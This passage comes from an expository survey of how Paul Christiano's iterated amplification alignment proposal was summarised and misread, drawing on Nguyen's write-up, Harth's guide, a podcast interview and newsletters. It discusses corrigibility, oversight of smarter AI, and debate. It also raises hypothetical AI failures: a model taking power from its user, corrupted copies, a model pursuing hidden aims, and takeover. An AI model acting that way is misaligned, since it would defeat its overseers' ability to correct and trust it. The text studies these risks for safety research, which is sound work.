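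Nguyen explains the distinction well a few pages later, so she understood it. Suppose a user wants an AI to paint a wall blue. An intent-aligned AI has the goal of painting the wall whatever colour the user wants, and it remains intent-aligned even if it misjudges the colour or paints badly. Nguyen distinguishes this AI from one whose goal is to paint the wall blue, one that succeeds in painting it blue, one that tries to do what is morally right, and one that does what is morally right. None of these five properties implies any of the others.

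She concludes that the proposal must also make the AI reasonably competent, so that it might paint unevenly but would not knock down the house. Christiano added that safety also depends on how people use the AI. They can make a well-intentioned AI more competent, or keep it away from jobs where failure would be catastrophic, as they would with a well-intentioned human assistant.

The word "safe" probably caused the slip. Nguyen introduces the proposal as an answer to "the AI safety problem", which most people take to include accidents. One post in the sequence explains the narrower meaning of alignment, but Cotra's summary does not draw the distinction. In the half Christiano did not review, Nguyen uses the phrase "catastrophic mistakes" again, promising to explain how to stop the AI making them during amplification. But the problems she covers there are copies that turn malign and inputs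 that corrupt them, which Christiano did want to prevent.

### How the training runs

Nguyen calls the proposal an attempt at a safe and powerful version of "self-play methods", in which a system learns by playing against itself. Christiano said that the proposal had no particular connection with self-play. He wanted to compete with all of reinforcement learning and with deep learning more broadly, and thought that imitation might turn out to be the main way of training powerful AI. He also pointed out that expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero uses, does not need an opponent. DeepMind's MuZero uses it on single-player games.

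This error probably comes from the comparison with AlphaGo Zero. Cotra built her summary around it, and Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) calls the program a "proof-of-concept" for his strategy. AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of each game and also learns from its own search, and a newcomer can't tell which of these the comparison is about. Christiano's post answers this by describing a model that learns to predict what a slower process will decide, and it suggests question answering as a use outside Go. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes the scope more accurately, saying that the approach is largely based on AI systems that learn but may work for others.

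The error spread even after the correction was printed. In an online bibliography, the abstract of Nguyen's document says that Christiano's agenda aims to find "a safe and powerful version of self-play methods".

Nguyen also thought that the rounds of distillation and amplification might take anywhere from a few seconds to millennia. Christiano replied that they happen in parallel with ordinary training and take "exactly as long as ML training". In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the amplified system improves as the model it is built from improves, and the model "chases this moving target". The four processes in the OpenAI experiments also ran at the same time. Cotra's numbered models, A[0], A[1] and A[2], are therefore best read as snapshots of one model during one training run, rather than products of separate projects. If every round needed a full run of its own, twenty rounds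 would take about twenty times as much training as one, and developers who skipped the rounds would have a large advantage.

The picture of separate projects fits what Nguyen calls the ideal outcome, in which researchers discover safe procedures and build one system that applies them to itself until it becomes the strongest possible AI. Christiano thought this was an overstatement, and suggested saying instead that it becomes the best AI developers could train with the available data, computation and methods. He hoped people would use iterated amplification every time they trained a system with deep learning, and he expected many separate systems with fairly narrow abilities. The aligned systems would look basically the same as the unaligned ones developers would otherwise have trained.

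Nguyen describes inventing a particular machine, while Christiano describes something closer to a new standard procedure for training. Nguyen's picture may have come from Cotra's example of a single superhuman assistant, or from older writing on AI safety in which one AI rewrites itself until nobody can control it. Christiano warned Nguyen that people in AI safety usually mean something different by "self-improving" than she did. He also said that no AI has to manage the process, because amplifying and distilling are just programs that call the model, and developers can run them repeatedly.

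Nguyen and Christiano also had different ideas of partial success. Nguyen's example is an AI that cannot manipulate physical objects but proves theorems better than people do, and so helps them find another design for safe AI. Christiano said he would describe partial success as aligned AIs that fall short of what the available techniques, data and computation could produce but still help people in important ways.

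Nguyen gives a general definition in which amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, and distillation then lowers it to X + a − d. A round is useful only if a is greater than d. If ability starts at 10 and each round gains 5 and loses 2, the trained model reaches 13 after one round and 22 after four. If each round loses 6 instead, the model gets worse every time. She applies the same terms to revising a draft after feedback and to imitating a karate master. Christiano replied that he did not mean to define anything so general that it applied outside machine learning. He also said he had not added much to the argument that such a loop could be powerful, since other people had already made it.

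One of Christiano's comments seems to be missing a "not". He writes that if developers use expert iteration to optimise a reward function, its power will not be limited in the same way, "but it will be safe". He was explaining why Nguyen should discuss safety before power, so he must have meant it would not be safe. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* he says that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

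Nguyen begins the summary by saying that IDA "stands for Iterated Amplification", and readers on both forums asked why the acronym has a D. It stands for distillation, and one EA Forum commenter was glad it was included. The commenter had first assumed that an AI would have to split up every task explicitly while people were using it, which sounded too slow to be competitive. Distillation avoids this slowness, but developers then have to check that compressing the process has not removed the safety properties that were the reason for splitting up tasks.

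### Approval and corrigibility

The correction about corrigibility differs because Nguyen had reported Christiano accurately. She wrote that his intuition in April 2018 was that a corrigible AI is also intent-aligned, but an intent-aligned AI need not be corrigible. She quoted his example of an AI that effectively pursues someone's long-term values and temporarily takes power away from them to expand faster. Christiano commented, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)."

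He suggested cutting the point and gave three claims that mattered more. If people want a corrigible agent, an intent-aligned agent will try to be corrigible. If corrigibility is easy, the agent will probably succeed. And corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome. These claims connect intent alignment and corrigibility through what the user wants, so neither has to follow from the other by definition.

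A reader asked what a corrigible AI that was not intent-aligned would look like. Someone gave the example of a user who trusts an agent to act on its own best guesses and would even prefer it not to be corrigible, perhaps so that other people can predict its behaviour. If the agent knows this and still keeps handing control back to the user, it is corrigible but not intent-aligned, because it is not doing what the user wants.

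Nguyen makes a more common mistake about approval when she says that the AI takes only actions it imagines the user would approve of. Christiano replied that the overseer whose approval counts is a team of a human and AIs, because an unaided person "won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all". Nguyen could have got this idea from either the 2014 essay on approval-directed agents or Zhu's FAQ, because each introduces approval as a rating from unaided people. A reader who assumes the user is unaided will reasonably conclude that the AI can never do anything the user cannot judge.

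Nguyen gives two reasons for basing the AI's behaviour on approval. The AI would have an incentive to find out what its user wants, and it should easily infer that the user would not approve of losing control. Christiano said the first was not quite how he thought about it and the second was "the key thing". He added a reason she had missed. If the AI is meant to be weaker than its overseer, seeking approval does not limit its abilities, because it can rely on the overseer's long-term judgement. A chess novice whose coach marks every move can likewise carry out a plan that only the coach understands. Christiano thought maximising approval might be acceptable within iterated amplification even if it would be too limiting on its own.

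Rohin Shah, who reviewed the document for his newsletter, found the visible errors more useful than a corrected text. The person who promoted it on LessWrong agreed, saying that the contrast between Nguyen's interpretation and Christiano's responses made it easier to find the right interpretation. Passages without Christiano's comments lack this benefit.

### Kim, the crush and the Roman Empire

The unreviewed half covers most of what short accounts leave out. Nguyen explains reliability amplification with a person, Kim, who is very unlikely to steal for fun but whose motives have a small chance of changing each year. Kim can probably go a lifetime without stealing. If Kim's life is extended by 10,000 years to attempt a longer task, Kim will quite likely steal at some point. The risk also grows when a system expands by adding copies. Nguyen's remedy is to add two more Kims and allow a theft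 only if the majority approves.

She gives no numbers, but suppose Kim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing in any year. The chance of at least one theft in 10,000 years is then about 63 per cent. With three Kims voting, it falls to about 0.03 per cent, if their lapses are independent and last only a year.

But Nguyen also says that Kim is more likely to steal again after doing it once. If the change were permanent, each Kim would have a 63 per cent chance of having gone wrong by the end, and there would be about a 69 per cent chance that at least two of the three had, so the vote would be slightly less reliable than a single Kim. Triple checking therefore depends on replacing copies that go wrong, or on starting each subtask with a fresh copy of a sound model. Nguyen notes that the danger is greater when developers base later subsystems on a malign one, which could easily happen in a scheme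 where each model helps to train the next.

Security amplification deals with a weakness that all the copies share. For example, Kim will always steal if Kim's crush suggests it. The other two copies of Kim have the same crush, so all three vote to steal. The defence is to limit how much each copy sees.

Nguyen imagines asking an AI with internet access why the Roman Empire was so successful. Something online would corrupt any copy of the AI that read everything relevant, so the top copy sees only the question and knows that the internet exists. The copies pass down smaller and smaller questions until the lowest ones look up tiny facts, and the top copy receives the combined answers without reading the details. Whatever divides up the material must be too simple to corrupt, such as Nguyen's example of a mechanism that cuts text into ten-word strings. The cutting may well be safe, but ten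 words is too long by Christiano's standards, since he already felt unsafe about a set of inputs that covers phrases of only about seven words.

Nguyen names meta-execution as the current proposal for amplifying both capability and security, but says she will not explain it. Readers therefore learn why copies should see very little, but not how they could reason together under that restriction. Her account of HCH does include part of the answer, that messages can contain pointers to other copies. She does not mention Christiano's admission that meta-execution could not work on its own.

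Unlike the sequence, Nguyen also explains how Christiano hoped to achieve informed oversight. Christiano proposed a property called ascription universality, which a system has if its beliefs are always at least as good as those of any sufficiently simpler system. A trained model uses less computation than the team overseeing it, so if the team had this property and the difference were large enough, the model could not know anything relevant that the team did not. For example, if the model recommended a tram route because it had noticed a flaw in how the team checks costs, the team would know about the flaw too. Nguyen adds that nobody had specified how to measure simplicity or how large the difference must be.

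She also points out that informed oversight conflicts with security amplification. The model in training might produce an output that corrupts the team, so each member should see only a small part of it. That makes it harder for the team to understand what the model is doing.

Nguyen ends with ways the proposal could fail. Some tasks may not divide, just as nine people cannot complete a pregnancy in one month. She also credits Wei Dai with the worry that an amplified system might gain abilities in a dangerous combination. For example, designing more destructive nuclear weapons may be easier to split up than finding ways for people to cooperate. Another objection concerns her earlier claim that a partly corrigible AI will become more corrigible as it improves. An AI that wants as much approval as possible might find that slightly careless work gets more approval because it is faster, and become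 less careful over time.

Nguyen had written that HCH does not depend on how difficult a task the person at the top can solve alone, but also that the person must be above some threshold of ability. A reader questioned the first statement. Nguyen explained that she meant the kind of reasoning matters, not the person's working memory. If the person at the top had half as much time, the helpers could do the missing thinking. She granted that this assumes extra time lets people do more of the same thinking rather than giving them a different kind of insight.

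### The human's role in later rounds

In a footnote, Nguyen disagrees with Cotra's description of amplification as "an interactive process directed by human decisions", which Nguyen takes to mean that a human will always lead the team. She finds that plausible while the AI is still learning to divide up tasks. But she expects the AI to carry out both steps by itself later, since a system that had to wait for a person would lose to its competitors.

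Cotra may not have meant to claim that much, since she was contrasting amplification with tree search and does not say how long the human must stay involved. But her formula includes the human in every round. Nguyen's position agrees with Issawiki's and fits the OpenAI experiments better, because a model took over most of the expert's work in those experiments.

One commenter thought that the footnote contradicted Nguyen's own summary, which describes an AI "that we can still correct once it's running". If another AI is the overseer, it is unclear who "we" are. Someone suggested that people could still order a halt and have the AI let them change its algorithm. This resolves the contradiction but requires a lot of corrigibility, because people who no longer direct the work won't know that they need to intervene unless the AI keeps them informed.

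### Harth's guide and the comparison with debate

Rafael Harth (2020) wrote *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* to explain the proposal to readers who had found other accounts confusing or intimidating. He had found all of them confusing himself. He wrote the guide before Nguyen published her document, but it came out three months after hers. The guide introduces his own sequence on factored cognition. In the *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, he describes himself as one person who had just finished a master's degree, and contrasts his mathematical approach with Ought's experiments.

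Nguyen begins with the danger of powerful AI and the kind of safety Christiano wants, while Harth begins with outer alignment. Harth says it is hard to define a training procedure that scales to very capable systems and rewards what people really want. He argues that this would be a problem even if progress were gradual, people could turn AI systems off, and AI took another fifty years to overtake humans. Like the OpenAI paper, he uses the example of economic decisions. Their effects appear slowly, so training needs someone to judge a decision in advance, which is difficult if the AI is more capable than the judge. In his view, the AI therefore has to help with its own training.

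He then follows a person called Hannah through two rounds of distillation and amplification before introducing HCH. Each model imitates Hannah when she has access to the previous model, so replacing every model in the diagram with what it imitates produces a tree of Hannahs. Nguyen presents HCH as the reason to believe in the scheme before explaining how training approximates it. Harth's order is easier to follow because the reader has already seen every part of the tree by the time HCH appears.

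Harth next explains where the scheme needs factored cognition. Suppose the current model can answer "super hard" questions and Hannah wants to answer a "super-duper hard" one. She has to split it into subquestions that are at most super hard and whose answers together settle the original. If no such split exists for even one step up in difficulty, progress may stop at that level. It may also stop if a split exists but Hannah is not clever enough to find it, and this second possibility leads Harth to discuss debate.

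In debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed, two copies of one model argue before a human judge. Suppose one copy argues that the river tram would carry more passengers than the buses. The other attacks its estimate of how many people live near the stops, then the figure for one stop, and finally the claim that residents can reach that stop by a footbridge. Hannah, the judge, cannot assess the whole forecast, but she can look for the footbridge on a map. She decides the whole debate on this last point, and she must rule against a debater who changes the subject. Harth considers this fair because the critic could have attacked anything and chose what looked weakest. This reasoning fails if the critic cannot find the real flaw.

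Harth compares the two methods by which part of the tree each uses in a training step. Amplification uses one question and its immediate subquestions, while a debate follows a single path from the top to the bottom. If every question splits into three and the tree has ten levels below the first question, it contains 88,573 questions, and a debate visits eleven of them. Those eleven can be informative about the rest only because the debaters choose the path. In debate, Hannah only has to judge whether a split is valid, whereas in amplification she has to find the subquestions herself, unless developers train a model to do it or she uses the current model to help find a good split.

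Other people had already paired the two proposals. Slides published as the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019) present both under the problem of providing a training signal. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, called the two "pretty closely related" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Pairing them makes the burden on the human much clearer than Cotra or Nguyen made it. It also presents Christiano's proposal as one of two ways to get a good training signal, which is close to how the OpenAI paper presented it.

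The drawback is that Harth leaves out much of Christiano's case for safety. He does not mention corrigibility, reliability amplification or informed oversight. He requires distillation to preserve alignment, by which he means that if Hannah is honest, the model should be honest too. He has in mind a system that only answers questions, which he considers safer than an assistant that acts by itself, and he acknowledges in a footnote that this may not represent the original agenda. He says that outer alignment is only part of the problem. An AI must also pursue the goal that its training rewards, which he calls inner alignment, and it must be competitive in both training cost and performance. But he discusses inner alignment mainly as something debate might help with, since one debater could use tools for inspecting models to expose the other. His comparison omits Christiano's own work on worst-case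 behaviour, which Nguyen covers under adversarial training.

Harth also says debate has the drawback that every round needs a human judge, so developers would have to train a second model to imitate the judge. But OpenAI had needed a similar model, H′, for amplification, so the two methods differ less in this respect than they appear to.

One commenter who had read or skimmed all the explanations Harth listed thought his was the best. Another had not realised from reading it that iterated amplification and HCH were different. Harth does distinguish them, with an example from chess. An infinite tree of Hannahs could play perfectly by exploring every possible game, but no model trained by iterated amplification could, because it has to find its answers in far less time than the tree would take.

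## Podcast interviews and Robert Miles's video

In October 2018, the month before Christiano's sequence began, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2018) published the podcast interview that Nguyen found useful but incomplete. It later rebroadcast the interview, which lasts almost four hours because the producer liked the first session so much that the team recorded another 90 minutes. The host, Robert Wiblin, called the interview "the top resource" he would recommend to people who wanted to understand the problem and help with it.

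Only a small part of the interview is about iterated amplification. Christiano's explanation of the proposal and of people's reactions to it takes up about 3,000 of the transcript's roughly 46,000 words. Later remarks about Ought, MIRI and the work still to do raise the share to perhaps a tenth. Wiblin chose to start with strategy because he understood it better than the technical side and didn't want to be "floundering right off the bat". Listeners therefore hear more than an hour about competition, the pace of change and forecasts before Christiano describes the proposal.

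### Twenty overseers, one step behind

When Wiblin asked him to explain the idea briefly, Christiano said that the usual arguments that alignment is intractable involve a human trying to train a superintelligence. Many existing techniques also depend, sometimes implicitly, on a person being able to understand what the AI is doing. He proposed splitting the problem in two: training an aligned AI when the overseer is smarter than it is, and producing an overseer that smart.

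Christiano then described the loop in which a person stays ahead of the AI by using copies of it as assistants. He said in his first answer that by the end of training the human's role becomes "kind of minimal", and a few copies of the AI together oversee its further training. Cotra's formula has a human in every round, though Nguyen argued in a footnote that this could not continue.

Wiblin asked how the human and the AI could be smarter than the AI they were trying to train. Christiano compared this to one smart person being overseen by 20 people who are very slightly less smart. If the AI thinks for two seconds before each decision, 20 copies have 40 seconds of thinking between them to judge it. Christiano said it was an open question whether the copies could divide up that work well enough to make up for being a little worse individually, as the scheme requires.

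He stressed that the difference was tiny, "like they're one gradient step behind". A gradient step is one of the many small adjustments that training makes to a neural network. Before each step, the AI being trained is identical to the copies on the team. The team scores the AI's action, and training changes the AI slightly to make it score better. Copies of the improved AI can then oversee the next step.

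This settles the length of a round, which Nguyen got wrong in her write-up. In Christiano's spoken version, a round is part of ordinary training. But he mentioned this in passing, and a listener without a technical background could easily miss it.

Christiano gave the team two jobs. The first is to score actions, perhaps by breaking the question of how good an action was into easier questions. The second is to make sure the AI behaves well in situations unlike those it was trained on. The team could invent situations in which the AI might misbehave, made so that the AI can't tell them from real ones, or inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of trouble. Christiano said researchers understood this second job less well.

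Wiblin summed this up as a group of somewhat weaker AIs and humans testing a smarter one in specially designed scenarios. Christiano broadly agreed, but said that scenarios were only one possible form of testing and that a major part of the group's work was setting the AI's incentives. When Wiblin asked what "incentives" meant, Christiano explained how scores change the network. These clarifications took a couple of minutes, whereas Nguyen's misreadings stayed in her draft until Christiano reviewed it.

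### What listeners did not hear

Christiano described only reward-based training, in which the AI learns to maximise the team's scores. Cotra's summary and the OpenAI paper mostly describe training by imitation. The interview explanation is closer to what Wei Dai later recorded as Christiano's usual meaning of "distillation", but it did not use that word. Wiblin introduced the scheme as "iterated intelligence distillation and amplification", and nobody explained the name.

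The interview also leaves out HCH, so listeners get no picture of the ideal that the training is supposed to approach. Christiano doesn't explain in this passage why the AI should stay aligned from one step to the next, saying only that "hopefully at each step it remains aligned". His main reason for that hope in the sequence is corrigibility, which comes up well over an hour later, when Wiblin asks what people in the effective altruism movement get wrong about AI. Christiano says that they often think about how to communicate everything people value to an AI, and that they should instead aim for an AI that helps people understand and correct it. He doesn't connect this with amplification, and a newcomer probably wouldn't either.

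Errors in one online copy of the transcript made the vocabulary even harder to follow. It has "endured amplification" for "iterated amplification", and it has Christiano saying that an important function of safety teams is to "make the AI blind", where he must have said "aligned". Where Wiblin suggested making the training method corrigible, it has "courageables".

### The world around the proposal

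Christiano said much more about why anyone would want such a scheme. He said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, "the only reason there's a problem", because people who would like to develop AI slowly cannot do so while others hurry. Shortly afterwards he qualified this, saying that people would want to go quickly even without competition, and that the problem might then be a third as large.

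He also expected change to be gradual, with perhaps two years between AI having a very large economic effect and AI doing everything, though he knew most people would call this fast. Gradual change matters to the proposal because the first human-level AI would then arrive in a world already full of systems almost as good. Its developers could not send it out to take over every computer, since weaker AIs would already have taken the easy ones. They also could not limit it to a few tasks with clearly defined goals, because they would have to compete with everyone else's AI at whatever people wanted done.

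This is why Christiano demands that aligned AI be competitive, a subject Cotra covers briefly. A company with a long lead might manage with a safe AI that was slow or could do only a few things. But in the world Christiano described, developers need a method that works for any task.

Gradual change would also give people time to learn from their mistakes. Christiano compared gradual change to pressing a new button every day, where a bad result makes for an unhappy day but isn't the end of the world "until you push the button the 60th time".

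Wiblin asked how much of the uncertainty about the outcome came from technical research and how much from the behaviour of companies and governments. Christiano thought the largest source was how hard the problem turns out to be. Next came people's behaviour, including how much they invest in safety and whether they can reach agreements, and then research done in advance. He still thought the research was worth doing, because increasing it by 10 per cent would be "incredibly cheap", while an equal change in people's behaviour would be a huge undertaking.

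A listener therefore hears about iterated amplification as one part of Christiano's view of the future, and a part he did not consider decisive. This context gives the proposal a purpose that is hard to find in Cotra's pseudocode, but it also makes the proposal seem to depend on Christiano's forecasts. Someone who expects one laboratory to pull far ahead could reject his account of the economy and still need a way to oversee a system smarter than its developers.

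### Objections

The discussion of objections began with an admiring email from a listener, who wrote that many people considered iterated amplification the most promising approach to alignment, largely because it was the only real proposal anyone had made. Wiblin asked Christiano whether this was right and how others had reacted.

Christiano agreed that very few people were trying to write down a complete scheme. MIRI cared about the question but thought a direct attempt was hopeless, and most machine learning researchers saw little value in planning for systems that nobody had built yet. He then listed the criticisms himself:

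- To organise 20 aligned AIs into a team that is smarter than its members and still aligned, developers would already have to understand alignment so well that they would not need the rest of the scheme.
- It may be impossible to make sure that each new AI behaves acceptably in situations unlike its training.
- The scheme may be unnecessary. Developers might need an AI only for one "pivotal act", an action that greatly improves the world's position, or the problem might turn out to be easy.

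On the second, he said he saw no fundamental reason it should be impossible, but that it "currently looks really hard". The third conflicts with his account of a competitive world in which developers can't pick their tasks. He did not answer the first, which resembles Yudkowsky's objection about groups whose members don't understand what the group is doing. Wiblin called the reply "a great answer", praised Christiano for putting forward ideas at all, and moved on to the topic of debate. When the objection came up again in the discussion of MIRI, Christiano said that MIRI would want to solve that problem first, and the conversation turned to Ought.

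In the section on Ought, Christiano, who was on its board, described its main project, on factored cognition. He said that splitting a task into small pieces makes it manageable and also makes it easier to judge whether the system working on each piece has behaved well. The second reason is easy to miss in the written accounts.

Wiblin spent more time on the second objection. Christiano explained it with the comparison to evolution from his 2014 essay. Training might produce an AI that does what people want in every training situation while aiming at something else, just as evolution selected humans for having offspring but left them caring about many other things. Wiblin found this "kind of persuasive" and asked for the counterargument.

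Christiano answered that evolution involved no serious effort to prevent this, whereas developers can look for situations in which the AI's aims would differ from theirs and train on those. A designer of humans who noticed that they seemed to care about art could give them many opportunities to make art and select against those who then had no children. He granted that this might not work, but thought that because evolution included no such effort, the analogy showed only that a problem was possible.

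Wiblin suggested that it would also help to keep correcting the AI as it changed. Christiano agreed and gave a reason related to amplification. He thought it would be easier to train an AI to be really helpful, and not to kill everyone, than to give it an exact idea of what a good future contains. Critics would say that humans are too slow to keep correcting increasingly advanced systems, but he replied that the current generation of AIs would do most of the correcting.

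Wiblin then asked whether humans would eventually disappear from the process. Christiano said the process would always be anchored to what a human would have said, even if humans stopped taking part after some year. He imagined people handing over in 2042 to a system they already trusted. That system would have had no training on events in 2043, so it would have to be robust enough to help train its own successor. This answer, which came from a question about MIRI, explains the human's "minimal" role better than his earlier account did.

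### How close it was

Wiblin asked what prevented OpenAI from using amplification or debate straight away, and Christiano described three difficulties. First, running either scheme at scale would take a lot of engineering, including training models to approximate the judge, because human judgements are expensive. Second, researchers did not know whether the schemes were a good idea, and finding out would require both experiments with people and philosophical work on what a superintelligent AI should do. Third, the AI of 2018 was barely capable of an interesting debate, though developers could wait for that to improve.

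He considered the second difficulty the most important. He thought people would realistically be able to train a powerful AI this way fairly soon, and that the hard part would be reaching the point "where we actually believe that's a good idea". Zhu's FAQ had listed four open problems that summer. Christiano ranked them and added that the method might become usable before anyone knew it was safe.

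Wiblin also asked Christiano how likely he was to think, looking back from 50 years in the future, that his view had been broadly correct and MIRI's wrong. Christiano started with 50 to 70 per cent for his view being clearly right, remarked that this was "pretty high", and lowered it to 50 to 60. He gave 10 or 20 per cent to having been clearly wrong, in which case his part in the debate would have "just made things worse". The rest covered outcomes in which both sides were partly right or both badly wrong. These estimates concern the general dispute over whether anyone can align systems like existing ones, not whether iterated amplification will work.

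### Debate becomes the easier story

Debate gets more time than amplification in the interview, and it also dominates the notes that 80,000 Hours wrote for the episode. The notes start with a person who has to choose between experts who disagree, and 80,000 Hours asks if enough arguments and counterarguments would reveal who was right. The notes mention "several concrete methods" that OpenAI was developing, but describe only debate and never name amplification.

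Christiano told Wiblin that many people found the alignment problem unclear in the abstract, and that debate had helped them see what researchers were trying to solve. Debate may be easier to grasp because people are used to watching others argue. His example was an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up on everything they can't understand. A second AI that argues against the design gives them another option.

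Christiano saw debate as very similar to his own proposal, amplification, since both use AI to help people evaluate AI, and he thought it very likely that either both would work or neither would. Someone who remembers only debate has therefore understood much of the motivation for amplification, but is missing the idea of a model overseen by copies of itself.

Christiano's answer to one of Wiblin's questions about debate also applies to amplification. Wiblin asked how useful it would be to raise a judge's accuracy from 60 per cent to 70 or 80. Christiano said that a judge who made random errors 40 per cent of the time would be "totally fine", because the errors would average out. If 101 judgements were each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Christiano worried instead about a judge who was consistently wrong about certain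 kinds of question. More judgements would not correct those errors, and neither would a team of identical copies.

### Robert Miles and the surpassed teacher

In 2019, Robert Miles made the video that Nguyen grouped with Cotra's summary. He built it around the question of how to keep improving once you are better than any teacher. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. In Machine Ethics' *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, he called himself a science communicator and populariser and said his channel was aimed "a bit more at the general public". His viewers were probably less likely than Cotra's readers to know why anyone would doubt that a well-trained AI was on their side.

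The question introduces the loop well because it starts from something familiar. A student who only copies a teacher stops at the teacher's level, and Christiano's team of 20 offers one answer to how the student could go further. But this covers only half of Cotra's question, because it leaves out alignment. AlphaGo Zero had already surpassed every human teacher, and its progress could be measured by the rules of Go. For an AI that advises a city on its trams, an explanation also has to cover who decides what counts as improvement.

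### Later conversations

Asya Bergal and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, spoke to Christiano in 2019 for a project on why some researchers were hopeful about advanced AI. Bergal's summary of the conversation, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), mainly lists seven disagreements with MIRI. It includes one sentence on iterated amplification, about why research into it would probably be useful even if human-level AI did not resemble the systems of the time.

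He had explained the reasoning behind this to Wiblin. He said an alignment researcher can treat machine learning as a black box that produces outputs, receives scores and gets better at earning them, so a new kind of network changes little if it still fits that description. AI Impacts also recorded a more modest defence, that even if iterated amplification was not the answer, it probably shared subproblems with whatever would matter later. On this view the proposal could be valuable even if it failed as a plan, whereas the listener who emailed 80,000 Hours had admired it as the only complete plan.

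Two of the disagreements make Christiano's standards clearer than his explanation to Wiblin did. His criterion for success was that humans leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built those intelligences. They don't have to guarantee that every later AI will be aligned. This fits the handover he had imagined for 2042, in which a trusted system takes over training its successor. It is also a weaker goal than the endless chain of aligned models that some readers expected from the scheme.

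The other concerns evolution. Christiano had told Wiblin that evolution never tried to keep humans true to its objective. Bergal reports a more positive version, that people could probably breed friendly, docile animals slightly smarter than humans if they tried. The comparison is easy to grasp, but breeders would have to judge the friendliness of animals smarter than themselves, which is the problem amplification is meant to solve. Christiano also told AI Impacts what might change his mind, including whether future AIs became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight.

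By 2021, amplification had become background for explaining debate. In an AXRP episode about debate, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Beth Barnes of OpenAI what it was, and she started by relating it to Christiano's scheme. In his introduction, Filan advised listeners who already knew the basic proposal to skip to the 13th minute, where the discussion turned to which problems debate does and does not solve. Three years earlier, Christiano had explained amplification first and then described debate as similar.

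By 2023, Christiano's public image had moved well beyond iterated amplification. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him that year, the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had earlier led the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the model for outputs they would prefer. One chapter near the end, starting after two and three-quarter hours, covers how he came to invent RLHF.

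Patel's announcement, *Paul Christiano – Preventing an AI Takeover*, lists regrets about RLHF, timelines, company policies on scaling up AI, and Christiano's current research on a new proof system that might explain a model's behaviour. Iterated amplification is not on the list. A listener who first heard of Christiano this way would know him for RLHF, in which people judge a model's work, and might never hear of iterated amplification, his plan for when people can no longer judge that work.

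## Newsletters, courses and reference pages, before and after Christiano moved on

In April 2018, Rohin Shah, whose essays on value learning alternated with Christiano's posts on the Alignment Forum, started the *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). This weekly email on alignment research, which eventually reached issue 173, included work on iterated amplification. Shah summarised new papers and posts in a paragraph or two and often added an opinion under his own name, so readers could tell it apart from the summary.

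### Shah's summaries

Shah summarized the OpenAI paper when it came out, and reprinted his summary in the Alignment Newsletter when the sequence reached the paper that winter. He starts with a huge tree of people, each of whom splits a question and hands the pieces to others until someone can answer them directly. He then replaces everything below the first level with the current model, so that a person splits the question only once. The model can keep learning as long as the person and the model together can answer questions that the model can't answer alone. Shah states this condition for progress more clearly than Cotra does in her pseudocode.

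Shah also explains, as most retellings do not, how the researchers handle questions that come with far more material than a person could read, such as whether a rocket is safe given its full design. They model the human as someone who can look at small pieces of the material at a time.

But Shah makes the proposal sound better established than it was. He says the "key insight" is that people can split even very difficult tasks into slightly simpler ones. Christiano and colleagues had assumed this, and a program did all the splitting in their experiments. Shah reports that amplification needed only slightly more training steps than supervised learning, but leaves out that it doubled the computation per question. He also leaves out that it needed far less supervision, which was the best evidence that a slow overseer could train a capable model.

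Shah's opinion makes up for some of this. He calls the paper his new favourite explanation of how iterated amplification works, but warns that it "does not explain a lot of Paul's thinking". He thinks it explains one training method that gives an AI a more intelligent and better informed overseer. The warning was fair, since Christiano says on the sequence's collection page that the intuitions behind the scheme may matter more than the scheme. But Shah doesn't say in that opinion what is missing, so a subscriber would have to learn about corrigibility elsewhere.

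Under a different heading, the same issue has an item directly relevant to training by imitation. A writer using the name capybaralet argued that copying a corrigible human means copying their planning, and that small errors in the copy could produce a planner with dangerous long-term aims. Shah thought this was much the same as the problem of inner optimisers, where training for one task happens to produce an agent that pursues a goal of its own. Nothing in the issue connects the item to the amplification summary, although the OpenAI experiments relied on imitation.

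In issue 7, Shah had condensed Yudkowsky's critique into a list of challenges, with Christiano's reply to each in brackets. The list includes the objections about groups of aligned agents and about workers who know only arithmetic. Shah summarises both sides accurately, but the format weakens the critique. Yudkowsky's main complaint in the text that MIRI published was that each reply seemed to solve one difficulty while making others worse, which a list of objections with separate answers can't show.

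The headlines of later issues were about the proposal's difficulties. Issue 81 led with universality, the hope that an overseer could know everything relevant that a model knows. Issue 104 led with "the perils of inaccessible information", and issue 132 with complex, subtly wrong arguments as an obstacle to debate. When a newcomer asked what had become of iterated amplification, Christiano gave the last two subjects as his reasons for looking beyond it.

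### A newcomer's question

The newcomer had found the sequence through the forum's FAQ and enjoyed the first few posts, then noticed that many of them dated from 2018. A March 2021 article by Christiano made it sound as though he had found problems and moved to a different paradigm. So the newcomer asked under the preface, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*

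Christiano answered that he still considered iterated amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems. Nobody had fully worked out the algorithm, and every existing version was unsatisfactory in some way, which was why the preface called the approach a research direction. He then described two limits.

The first concerns what a model trained this way can do, and he referred the newcomer to his post "Inaccessible Information". Roughly, a model may learn things that people cannot check, even with help. Suppose a network learns to forecast tram passenger numbers from patterns that nobody can put into words. A team that splits the question into parts people understand may never reproduce that forecast, so a model trained on the team's answers will do worse than one trained to predict passenger numbers directly.

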